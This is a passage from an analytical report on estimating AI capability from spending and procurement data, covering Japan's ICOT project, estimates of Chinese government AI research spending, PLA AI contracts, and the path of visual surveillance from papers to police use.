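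An analyst who had used actual spending and staff would have expected less from the project. The cuts also explain why ICOT did so little on speech and vision, but not why so few people wanted its machines. ICOT reached its target speed range on half the planned money, and Fuchi doubted he could have spent the rest. More money might have paid for a machine with 1,000 processors, but it would still have run programs in a language that few customers used.

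### The case for the project as research

Defenders say the project achieved its purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI set out to fund basic research that would benefit the whole world, and that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the goal. Furukawa similarly describes a shift from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to world science.

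The 1981 statements only partly fit this. The Japanese announcement, as Feigenbaum and McCorduck quote it, also promised to foster technology "for our own computer industry" and to give the country "bargaining power". MITI had also wanted industry to share the cost, which would be odd for a project with no commercial purpose.

The research itself has had good reviews. American experts who examined the project's progress up to 1987 praised its "superb software engineering design work". In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called it an outstanding success and judged that all the major hypotheses he tested, which were only some of the project's, had proved sound. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision of logic-based computing since 1979 and had lectured at the project's first conference, so he was not a detached judge. But *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) still credits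 ICOT with results in parallel machines, scheduling, databases and automated theorem proving, and with training a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak.

The project's most valuable result may be the training it gave researchers and engineers. A foreign reviewer's *ICOT Evaluation Report* counts this training among the successes that few outsiders had a chance to see, and the New York Times wrote in 1992 that the project had trained hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. Ray agrees that the experience of ICOT's 184 researchers might be one of its more important benefits, but could not tell when it would prove useful. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, finds that lending researchers to a temporary institute worked well in Japan, where people rarely changed employers, and that the project spread knowledge beyond its members,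 but doubts that ICOT is a model for later projects.

If the project's defenders are right about its purpose, foreign forecasters erred by treating a research programme as a product plan. That would not explain why so little of the research was put to use, even though the companies that had lent the researchers were among the world's largest computer makers.

Japanese firms readily adopted other kinds of AI. *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993) reports on visits to 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 by a panel that Feigenbaum chaired. The panel was studying expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. Feigenbaum later said that Japanese companies adopted such systems "without endless analysis and discussion", according to the Stanford University News Service, and one company, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million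 a year. Japan was therefore using AI profitably, but most of it did not come from the national project. An analyst watching only ICOT would have overestimated Japan's prospects in the 1980s and, after 1992, underestimated how much AI its industry already used.

### Money spent on an approach that did not win

The remaining explanation is that ICOT backed the wrong technology. Feigenbaum and Shrobe blame the manufacturers' disenchantment on the lack of useful applications and the reliance on Prolog, which was outside the mainstream. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) says the strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The machines were designed for an unusual language, so selling them would have meant asking customers to give up their existing software. At the 1992 exhibition, NEC left its logo off the equipment it had built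 for the project.

According to a *Nature* article from that year, quoted by Ray, other approaches to parallel computing, including neural networks, had looked more promising by the mid-1980s. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following written rules, and they are the basis of today's leading AI models. But MITI had told the Ministry of Finance that it would build a machine with 1,000 processors, and it felt bound to continue. ICOT did switch to another logic programming language when Prolog proved unsuitable, but it couldn't easily leave logic programming altogether.

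This explains why machines that met their speed target still had no buyers, so it accounts for more of the outcome than the budget cuts do. It is also compatible with the defenders' case, since research on a losing approach can still be good.

Capability is hard to estimate from research funding because a budget total doesn't show which technical approach the money supported. A yen spent on logic programming adds as much to the total as a yen spent on neural networks. Tracking capability over time would not necessarily have helped either. The natural measure for ICOT's machines was inferences per second, and an analyst who plotted it would have seen it reach the planned range about when MITI said it would. But this measured only how fast the machines ran logic programs, so it could not show that logic programming was falling behind other approaches.

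The American experts who reviewed the project in 1987 looked beyond its funding and staff numbers and worried about its reliance on logic programming. They also noted that ICOT was not working on neural networks. They thought the project's eventual value depended on how useful logic programming turned out to be, which was hard to predict. An analyst in their position could reasonably have given two forecasts, one assuming logic programming would prove useful and one assuming it would not. Japan as a whole was less exposed to this risk than ICOT, because Japanese companies were pursuing neural networks and Lisp in their own laboratories.

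MITI changed its method for the project's successor, a ten-year programme called Real World Computing. According to Ray, MITI planned to fund several research strategies at once and choose among them halfway through.

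## Estimates of the Chinese government's spending on AI research

On July 26, 2018, Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, told a breakfast meeting that China had spent an estimated $12 billion on "artificial intelligence systems" in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. China publishes no total for its government's AI research, so nobody could check her estimate for 2017 against an official figure.

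*China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) cited the claim alongside an estimate by the research firm Govini that the Pentagon had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. Together, the figures suggest that China was outspending the Pentagon on AI by about five to one. But Jamieson did not say that her figure was for the military or for research. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, she used it to put into perspective China's goal of a domestic AI industry worth $150 billion.

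MIT Technology Review called the origin of the $70 billion "something of a mystery". Two market forecasts from 2017 contain the same numbers. IDC (2017), a market research firm, put worldwide spending on "cognitive and artificial intelligence (AI) systems" at $12.0 billion that year, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Where Merrill Lynch Sees AI and Robot Stocks Going From Here* (2017) quotes a Merrill Lynch forecast, not specific to China, of $70 billion for AI-based analytics by 2020. The match may be a coincidence, but $70 billion for China alone in 2020 is hard to reconcile with IDC's forecast that the whole world would spend $57.6 billion in 2021.

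The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2019) wrote that Chinese national and local government spending on AI was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", and pointed to commitments by regional governments.

### An estimate built from the science budget

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), Acharya and Arnold of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated how much the government had actually spent on AI research. They began with the Finance Ministry's report for 2018, which shows that central and local governments spent 832.7 billion yuan on science and technology. That is $120.7 billion at 6.9 yuan to the dollar, the rate they used throughout.

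Three budget lines in the report cover civilian research: 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for experimental development. None of them mentions AI. Acharya and Arnold therefore looked for funding programmes whose projects they could read about, estimated AI's share of each programme, and assumed the same share for the whole budget line.

Acharya and Arnold used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China to estimate AI's share of basic research funding. They searched the titles and abstracts of its 2018 grants for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", and found 1,268 grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 per cent of the money. AI's share was 1.2 per cent in the foundation's own figures for its main programme, or 3.2 per cent with automation included. Acharya and Arnold settled on an estimate of 1 to 3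 per cent.

For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold used the National Key R&D Programs, which pay universities, institutes and companies to solve specified practical problems. They worked from 40 calls for proposals from October 2018 to August 2019, worth 13.6 billion yuan, because they had no record of what the programmes had spent. The calls described 594 sub-projects, of which 22 were about AI by a strict list of keywords and 85 by a generous list that accepted words like "smart" and "robot". The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold divided each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. AI's share came to 3 per cent by the strict list and 13 per cent by the generous one. They lowered the higher figure to 10 per cent, partly because many of the extra sub-projects were for robots and "smart" infrastructure and probably spent heavily on hardware.

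The military figure is a residual estimate, like the Pentagon's figure for Soviet military research. The ministry's itemised spending added up to 308.8 billion yuan less than its total. Acharya and Arnold followed earlier work by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao in assuming that this undisclosed money was military and that 60 per cent of it paid for research, which gives 185 billion yuan. They had no evidence of how much of that went to AI, so they assumed 1 to 10 per cent, roughly the same share as in civilian research.

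| Kind of research, 2018 | Total, billion yuan | AI share | AI research, billion yuan | AI research, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

Acharya and Arnold said the total had "very low certainty" and asked readers to treat it only as a rough order of magnitude. They concluded, with low to moderate confidence, that the government had spent a few billion dollars.

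They were more confident that the government had not spent tens of billions. The entire civilian research budget was about $63 billion, so spending $20 billion on AI would have taken nearly a third of it, while China was also investing heavily in many other technologies. This argument is stronger than the estimate because it hardly depends on keywords. It also rules out the $70 billion figure as research spending, since that is more than the whole civilian research budget.

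The United States planned to spend nearly $1 billion on civilian AI research in fiscal 2020 and about $4 billion on military AI research, so the US and Chinese governments were probably spending similar amounts. MIT Technology Review inferred that the United States might be outspending China on military AI, then sensibly corrected its article to be more cautious about the Chinese military figure, which has the least evidence behind it.

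### Which assumption matters most

Suppose each AI share is in the middle of its range and half the undisclosed money is military. The total is then 30.6 billion yuan, or $4.4 billion. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Range | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of basic research | 1–3% | 4.3–4.5 |
| AI share of applied research and development | 3–10% | 2.5–6.3 |
| Military share of the undisclosed money | 0–100% | 3.7–5.2 |
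| AI share of military research | 1–10% | 3.8–5.0 |
| Yuan to the dollar | 6.9 or 4 | 4.4 or 7.6 |

AI's share of applied research and development affects the total most, but the figure for it comes from a small sample. Acharya and Arnold examined calls worth 13.6 billion yuan to represent budget lines worth 371.8 billion, about 27 times as much. Most of the sampling period was in 2019, not 2018. Their decision to lower the share from 13 per cent to 10 took $1.6 billion off the upper estimate, as much as their whole lower estimate for applied AI research. The evidence on basic research is much better, but spending on it is too small to affect the total much.

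The last row of the table roughly adjusts for purchasing power. Salaries are lower in China, so a yuan buys more of a researcher's time there than its dollar value would buy in the United States. The rate of 4 is only an illustration. It would suit spending on staff but not spending on imported AI chips, which cost a Chinese laboratory at least as much as an American one. The right rate therefore depends on the share of the money spent on chips, which the budget does not give.

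Acharya and Arnold's low and high estimates of military AI research both assume that all the undisclosed money was military, which they considered highly unlikely, so actual spending could be below their low estimate. Most of the undisclosed money came from local governments, whereas Sun and Cao had studied only central spending. If only the central government's share of 88 billion yuan was military, the high estimate falls from 19 billion yuan to about 5 billion.

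### How much could analysts trace?

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, set four conditions for fairly comparing Chinese spending with US federal spending on AI research (Colvin, Babou and colleagues, 2019, *A Tentative Framework for Examining U.S. and Chinese Expenditures*). The money had to come from the central government, support research, focus on AI, and actually be spent. Their example of a fund that fails these conditions was a $15 billion AI fund announced by the city of Tianjin, which commentators had compared with American research budgets. It appeared to come from local government, was not focused on research, and was neither an actual outlay nor a yearly sum.

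The follow-up study, *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020), applied these conditions to civilian programmes in 2018 and found $138 million of spending that might be comparable. The table compares its results with Acharya and Arnold's figures for the same programmes, before they scaled those figures up to the whole budget.

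| Programme | AI by US budget category, $ million | AI by keyword or programme name, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| National Natural Science Foundation | 32 | 18–54 |
| National Key R&D Programs | 24 | 62–267 |
| New Generation AI Megaproject | 82 | 131 |
| Total | 138 | 211–452 |

The $138 million is a lower bound on traceable money, so it is consistent with an estimate of a few billion dollars for the whole government. The two studies' figures for the science foundation are fairly close. Their figures for the Key Programs differ mainly because the studies used different definitions of AI.

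Colvin and colleagues sorted projects into the 11 categories that the US government uses to report its own spending on computing research. Each project goes into only one category. Robotics and large-scale data analysis have their own categories, so a project to help a robot recognise objects may count as robotics rather than AI. A keyword search of the Key Programs found 61 projects, many of which mentioned artificial intelligence but had little or nothing to do with it. Colvin and colleagues put only 11 of the 61 projects, worth 162 million yuan, in the AI category.

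This definition is probably too narrow for a capability forecast. The American budget for 2020 had $654 million in the AI category and $319 million of AI research in the other ten categories, so the AI category misses a third of the AI money even in the United States, which devised it. But the keywords in the Chinese calls were plainly too broad. AI's share of the Key Programs was 0.7 per cent by the American categories. If Acharya and Arnold had applied that share to all applied research and development, their estimate would have been about $0.4 billion instead of $1.6 billion to $5.4 billion. The definition of AI therefore affects the total more than any assumption in the table above.

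Colvin and colleagues concluded that no credible national total was possible, and they would not have scaled up the AI share of either programme to produce one. The science foundation and the Key Programs accounted for only about 10 per cent of the $60 billion that Chinese central and local governments spent on non-defence research in 2018. These were among the most transparent programmes, so analysts probably could not examine the other 90 per cent as closely. Both teams had also chosen programmes known to fund AI, so AI's share of spending may be lower elsewhere.

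That conclusion is hard to avoid when trying to learn which government spends more on civilian AI research. It matters less for ruling out an extreme claim, because the total would be far below $70 billion even if the estimate of AI's share were off by a lot.

Even the traced money is not quite comparable. The AI Megaproject, a national programme launched in 2018, had a budget of 870 million yuan that probably covered its full three to five years. The $82 million is therefore probably not a yearly figure, and spreading it over three to five years would cut the $138 million to between $72 million and $83 million. Grants from the Chinese science foundation cannot pay senior researchers' salaries, while American grants can pay up to two months. Winners of Key Programs funding often have to add their own money, and the award announcements do not list those amounts.

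### Guidance funds and announced money

The largest announced sums come from government guidance funds, which the state sets up to buy shares in companies. Luong (2024) explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the government sets a target size and contributes 20 to 30 per cent of it. The rest is meant to come from private investors, though the investors are often state-owned companies and state-run banks.

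Acharya and Arnold left these funds out of their research total, because a company can spend an investment on anything. But they estimated separately how much the funds had invested in AI in 2018:

- They found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with targets adding up to $628 billion.
- Guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would leave these 48 with at most $209 billion.
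- If they invested a fifth of that in a year, as fast as the national fund for computer chips, they would have invested about $40 billion.
- If 5 to 20 per cent of that went to AI, the result is $2 billion to $8 billion.

So at most about 1 per cent of the announced money reached AI companies that year, and the companies would have spent only part of it on research. The upper figure may still be too high. Colvin and colleagues calculated from commercial databases that all venture capital investment in Chinese AI companies, including any from guidance funds, came to about $6 billion in 2018.

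Some of the announced money may never arrive. Shanghai's AI fund had a target of $15 billion but started work in August 2019 with a tenth of that amount. The money that does arrive may not go to promising research. Private investors in a guidance fund receive part of the government's share of the profits, while the government often bears most of the losses, so fund managers gain little by choosing risky start-ups that would mainly benefit the state. Acharya and Arnold write that much of the money went to established companies or to infrastructure such as industrial parks. Luong cites a market research firm's finding that many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

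### Newer figures

China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* gives planned government spending on science and technology for 2025 as 1.24 trillion yuan, 49 per cent more than the government spent in 2018. If AI had kept the shares that Acharya and Arnold assumed, AI research would have received $3 billion to $12 billion at their exchange rate. Its share has probably risen, since the science foundation's AI grants had already roughly doubled between 2014 and 2018. Another doubling would raise the range to $6 billion to $25 billion. The argument that ruled out spending of $20 billion a year on AI research in 2018 is therefore weaker now, though nobody has shown that the government spends that much.

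Estimates of government spending on science as a whole are more reliable. Caixin Global's *China Poised to Overtake US as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) describes an analysis by the Nature Index, which tracks scientific publishing. It found that, adjusted for purchasing power, Chinese government research spending rose 90 per cent between 2013 and 2023, to $133 billion, while American spending rose 12 per cent, to $155 billion. The Nature Index expects China to overtake the United States in 2028 or 2029. If both countries' spending kept growing at its 2013–2023 rate, China would move ahead around the end of 2026, so the forecasters must expect the gap to close more slowly than before.

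Wagner's *China Surpasses US in Research Spending* describes an OECD report that found China's total research spending, including that of companies, has caught up with America's and is higher after adjusting for purchasing power. Hvylya's *Nine of the World's Top Ten Research Universities* reports that the central government planned to raise its spending on basic research by 16.3 per cent in 2026. These figures do not separate AI from other science.

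Official categories can still mislead. Luong reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences devoted 170 billion yuan to basic research programmes in 2023, more than two and a half times what the Finance Ministry recorded as basic research for the whole country in 2018. Growth can't plausibly explain so large a difference in five years. The 2023 figure comes from the Academy's departmental budget, which probably covers much more than basic research. An analyst who compared the two numbers would mistake what is mostly a change of category for a boom in spending.

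State support for AI has also moved further from the research budget. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND report (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), describes industrial policy as increasingly driven by finance, with guidance funds, credit and official mandates replacing direct spending. It reports that subsidies, tax breaks and government purchases have been flat or falling since about 2022. An analyst who followed only the budget could conclude that state support had stalled when it was taking other forms.

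*New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (The Star, 2025) describes one of these guidance funds, a national AI fund run by a state-backed company. By June 2026 the fund was reportedly close to investing in the AI developer DeepSeek (Zhang, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, 2026). Acharya and Arnold had good reason to leave out guidance funds when much of the money was going to industrial parks. But an investment in a company that trains frontier models is much closer to research funding, even though it would not appear in the research budget.

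Some state support lowers developers' costs without giving them cash. American Affairs mentions vouchers for compute, subsidised data centres and rules that require government purchases. The House Committee on Homeland Security concluded in November 2026 that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute were helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Full Stack*, expect state support to speed up Chinese AI, especially through research, talent and cheaper compute. An analyst can learn more from the amount of compute a voucher buys than from the voucher's price, because the amount can go directly into an estimate of research effort.

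Much of the money will be wasted. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that the state has committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over 18 months, and that about 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Many of these companies were probably tiny, and the closures do not show how much state money was lost, but they make it risky to assume that each yuan committed buys the same amount of progress.

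### Using the figure in a forecast

A projected date depends heavily on how fast spending grows, and Acharya and Arnold could not estimate growth because they had enough data only for 2018. Jamieson's claim included growth of about 80 per cent a year, which made it more misleading than a single inflated total would have been. In the earlier invented example, raising growth from 20 to 80 per cent a year would bring the date forward from 2030 to 2027.

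The size of the budget matters more for secret military systems, because analysts cannot test them. The top of Acharya and Arnold's range is 4.3 times the bottom, or about 2.1 doublings of effort. At 8 points per doubling, as in the invented example, that difference changes the system's estimated current score by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20 points the rival still had to gain. The uncertainty is greater for military AI alone, where the top of the range is about ten times the bottom.

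The government's research budget is also only part of China's spending on AI. China Banking News cites an estimate that Chinese technology and telecoms companies would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, though much of that pays for data centres rather than research. A forecast for commercial models based only on public research money would leave out most of their funding. Public money is a better guide to university research and to the supply of trained people, who may take years to affect the leading models.

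Analysts could get a more useful series by repeating the same search of the same programmes every year. If the keywords overstated AI spending by the same factor each time, the growth rate would still be accurate, but that factor may change. Since 2017 the Chinese government has treated AI as a strategic technology, which gives officials and applicants a reason to put the term in project descriptions even if the work hasn't changed. Analysts would have to read a sample of the projects each year to estimate how much of the apparent growth came from wider use of the term.

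## Chinese military purchases and the step from research to use

A research budget doesn't show whether anyone is using the results. Purchases are closer to use, and China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish notices of some of theirs. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) reviewed eight months of these notices in *Harnessed Lightning*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The AI contracts whose prices they could see came to $49 million, but they estimated that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI systems and equipment.

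### Picking out the AI contracts

The PLA and the state-owned companies that make its weapons published 66,207 purchasing notices between March 30 and December 1, 2020. Fedasiuk and colleagues concentrated on the award notices because these show what the buyers agreed to purchase, whereas requirements and calls for bids show only what they wanted. About one award in eight was confidential or secret. The other 18,354 were public and covered purchases ranging from toilet seats to combat drones.

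A search of the contract names for 14 terms, among them "intelligent", "unmanned" and "learning", produced 523 matches. Fedasiuk and colleagues read through these and discarded 180, because "learning" had also found military education and "automatic" had found factory machinery. The remaining 343 were 1.9 per cent of the public awards. They sorted them by use:

| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
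| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation, command, target recognition and other | 92 | 27% |

The sorting of the contracts is rough. The team checked its labels against those of Elicit, an AI research assistant that had learned from some of the team's own. The two sets matched on only half the contracts at first, and on 62 per cent after a team member reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. The biggest category, vehicles, is also the vaguest. Nearly all the vehicle contracts described the product as "intelligent", but the notices rarely showed whether a drone could fly itself or needed a remote pilot, and the team counted off-the-shelf drones as AI-related.

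### From 1.9 per cent of contracts to $1.6 billion

Only 205 of the 343 contracts gave a price, and the average was about $240,000. For a yearly total, Fedasiuk and colleagues worked down from the defence budget instead:

1. Equipment took 41 per cent of China's official defence budget in 2017, the last year with a detailed breakdown.
2. If that share hadn't changed, equipment would take about $86 billion of the $209 billion budget for 2021.
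3. If AI's share of that money equalled its 1.9 per cent share of public contracts, the PLA would spend about $1.6 billion a year on AI.

The third step depends on two assumptions. The first is that the average AI contract is worth as much as the average equipment contract. However, the largest AI contract with a listed price was worth $3 million, while the equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft. The second is that AI makes up the same share of unpublished purchases as of published ones. This matters a great deal because the published contracts seem to cover very little of the money. If all 343 were of average value and buying continued at the same rate all year, a year's contracts would total about $120 million, or one-thirteenth of the estimate.

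Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the estimate | AI spending, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6 |
| Keep all 523 keyword matches | 2.5 |
| Use AI's share of contracts from the five main service branches (5%) | 4.3 |
| Use AI's share of contracts from all other buyers (1.1%) | 0.9 |
| Other equipment contracts are worth twice as much on average | 0.8 |
| Other equipment contracts are worth ten times as much on average | 0.2 |

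The army, navy and other service branches awarded a fifth of the public contracts but more than half of the AI ones. State-owned manufacturers, research institutes and military academies awarded most of the others. Manufacturers include the cost of parts in the price of weapons they later sell to the PLA, so the 5 per cent share may suit the PLA's own budget better. But the difference in contract size shifts the estimate in the opposite direction, possibly by more.

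Fedasiuk and colleagues call $1.6 billion a floor because AI is still an emerging technology, so more of the money goes to research and development than to off-the-shelf products, and because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. The official budget also leaves out some military spending, which would make the figure too low. But the equipment budget presumably pays for secret purchases too, and the calculation already counts 1.9 per cent of that budget as AI spending. Secrecy therefore makes the figure a floor only if AI's share is higher among secret purchases than among public ones, which may be true but can't be checked from public contracts.

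Fedasiuk and colleagues used Acharya and Arnold's high estimate of $2.7 billion as their upper bound for Chinese spending. That estimate covered military AI research in 2018, not equipment, so the upper and lower bounds measure different things. CSET nevertheless described Chinese spending as roughly equal to the US military's. Fedasiuk and colleagues put US military spending in 2020 at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Their Chinese figure covers both categories, so the comparable US total is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which suggests that the United States was spending more.

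An analyst can judge how far a capability has moved from research to use without knowing the total. The individual contracts are more useful, because each one identifies something a military organisation had decided to pay for. For example, in October 2020 the army ordered a swarm of target drones for about $900,000.

### Who sells AI to the Chinese military?

CSET later studied a much larger set of contracts in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's strategy of bringing the civilian and defence sectors closer together, partly so that the PLA can use civilian technology. McFaul and colleagues analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The 2,090 with prices added up to $535.5 million. The researchers did not scale this up to a national total and warned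 that the notices might not represent the PLA's AI purchases as a whole.

They found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more:

| Kind of supplier | Organisations | Contracts with prices, $ million | Average contract, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | 242.9 | 747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 100.8 | 170,000 |
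| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 43.4 | 161,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72 per cent of these suppliers, but state-owned enterprises received 63 per cent of the money. This helps to reconcile the two studies. Fedasiuk and colleagues were counting suppliers when they stressed that most were private companies founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues concluded that established defence organisations still lead, with newer companies playing a substantial part.

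The ownership categories rely on what companies disclose. The most successful company in the middle row, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, until iFlytek sold it, and iFlytek executives were still among its ultimate owners afterward.

Civilian suppliers make it harder to estimate military capability from military research spending. A drone company or a university may have developed its product with private investment or a civilian grant, and the PLA pays only for the version it buys. The PLA's capability can then improve without any rise in military research spending.

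Some of the notices were for research. Beijing University of Technology won a contract for a proof-of-concept prototype to help swarms navigate together, and Tsinghua University won one for a prototype system in which several AI agents cooperate. An award notice can therefore be for work at almost any stage of application, and a simple count of notices includes both early experiments and finished products.

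McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report this as a 16 per cent increase, but the difference between the counts is 20 per cent. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5 per cent. Fedasiuk and colleagues found 343 contracts in eight months of 2020, which would mean a much faster rise of about 38 per cent a year to 2024, but the comparison is unreliable because the later study used language models to help find contracts and explicitly included areas such as virtual reality and smart manufacturing. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is more believable because the method stayed the same, though some of it may reflect the PLA publishing a larger share of its purchases.

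### Visual surveillance from papers to use

Visual surveillance, the use of cameras and software to identify and follow people, is one of the few AI applications that researchers have measured at every stage from published papers to daily use. The main customers in these data are police forces, so it is a better guide to how research comes into use than to how quickly an army adopts it.

#### Papers

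*Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) counted English-language papers from 2015 to 2019 on six tasks: recognising faces, actions and emotions, counting crowds, detecting attempts to fool face recognition, and re-identification (recognising the same person at different times and places). It found about 14,000 papers, and China's share rose from 36 to 42 per cent. China published 4.2 times as many as the United States if countries split the credit for joint papers, or 3.3 times as many if each country gets full credit.

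China led mostly because it published so much computer vision research of every kind, not because its researchers were unusually interested in surveillance. In 2019, about 6 per cent of Chinese computer vision papers were on these surveillance tasks, compared with 4 per cent in the United States and 7 to 8 per cent in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Acharya and colleagues also warn that even the best data on papers would not reveal a country's capability, because other countries can use what its researchers publish.

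#### Accuracy on public tests

In one of its tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how well face recognition software from companies around the world can find a person in a large database of photographs. ASIS International's *Good with Faces* (2019) gives the share of searches that failed as 5 per cent in 2010, 4 per cent in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. An analyst in 2014 who assumed that the failure rate would keep falling by a fifth every four years would have forecast 3.2 per cent for 2018, and would not have expected 0.2 per cent until the late 2060s.

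NIST attributes the improvement to deep convolutional neural networks, which are well suited to images. As with protein structures, a new technique brought faster progress than the earlier trend suggested. The test was strong because NIST hid its 26.6 million photographs from the developers, who therefore could not fit their software to them.

Chinese developers did well in a related test, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. According to Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard*, the Chinese company Yitu came first for the second year in a row, and other Chinese organisations came second and fifth. The test measured these developers' ability, so nobody had to estimate it from their budgets. But the ranking used visa photographs and police mugshots, which are much easier to recognise than faces in a crowd.

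Re-identification has a benchmark closer to street surveillance, with footage from six cameras in a supermarket. Acharya and colleagues report that accuracy on it rose quickly from 2014 to 2019 and then levelled off at about 95 per cent. According to one of the leading papers, general improvements in training neural networks had contributed more than methods designed for re-identification. An analyst who counted only surveillance researchers would have missed most of the work behind the progress.

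#### Patents

Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, linked more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They classed a patent as surveillance-related if it contained any of a list of indicator words. Among the papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance-related patent rose from 50 per cent for papers from the 1990s to 79 per cent for those from the 2010s.

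ScienceBlog reports that the United States produced more of these papers than the next several countries combined, although China published far more surveillance papers in the CSET count. The patent study covers three decades and a single prestigious conference, which favours a country that was already strong in the 1990s. It also credits each paper to the country where its authors worked, so if a Chinese company patents a camera system based on American research, the paper counts for the United States. The data is therefore useful for tracing where ideas came from, but not which country is applying them.

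#### Purchases and use

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese police bought more face recognition after local unrest, mostly in the following quarter. They combined records of unrest with records of government purchases, drawn from almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to MIT News. To check that unrest was the cause, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest, and got similar results.

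They then looked for signs that the police were using the software. Weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government agencies had no such effect. Police forces that bought more face recognition also hired fewer staff afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This evidence is unusually good because it shows what changed after the purchase, as well as the contract itself. However, places with unrest also bought more high-resolution cameras, so the software may not be the only cause of these changes.

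Other evidence of use is less detailed. Acharya and colleagues cite reports that security forces in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to monitor 13 million Uyghurs by face recognition, but give no figures for its accuracy. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) describes an index that uses public sources to track four kinds of AI surveillance worldwide, including face recognition and "smart" policing.

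### Lags and breaks between the stages

It would be convenient if papers came first, then accuracy, then patents, purchases and use, with a steady delay between each. The stages of visual surveillance overlapped instead. Re-identification papers quadrupled between 2015 and 2019, the sharp fall in failed searches came between 2014 and 2018, and the purchase records cover 2013 to 2019. The clearest delays are short:

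- Convolutional networks spread through the face recognition industry in about five years.
- Police bought more face recognition within about three months of unrest.
- Two years after a company's first police contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 per cent more software products.

The last of these reverses the usual order, because the purchase came before the new products. Many of those products were for commercial customers, and the companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A forecast that treats purchases only as a result of research would omit the research that purchases pay for.

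The data also can't form a single series, because each stage counts something different and credits it differently:

| Stage | What researchers counted | Years | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | English-language papers on six tasks | 2015–2019 | Country where the authors worked |
| Accuracy | Failed searches in a photograph database | 2010–2018 | The industry worldwide |
| Patents | Papers from one conference cited in surveillance patents | 1990–2020 | Country where the paper's authors worked |
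| Purchases | Police contracts for face recognition | 2013–2019 | The place that bought it |
| Use | Unrest in places with more or less police AI | 2014–2020 | The place that used it |

An analyst who knows that failed searches fell from 4 to 0.2 per cent still can't predict how many more police forces will buy the software, because nobody has measured how accurate it must be before they start buying. The speaker-recognition forecast imagined at the start lacks the same measurement. To make it, an analyst would need to know how well each product performed when it was bought, and contract notices seldom include that information.

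### From a contract to routine use

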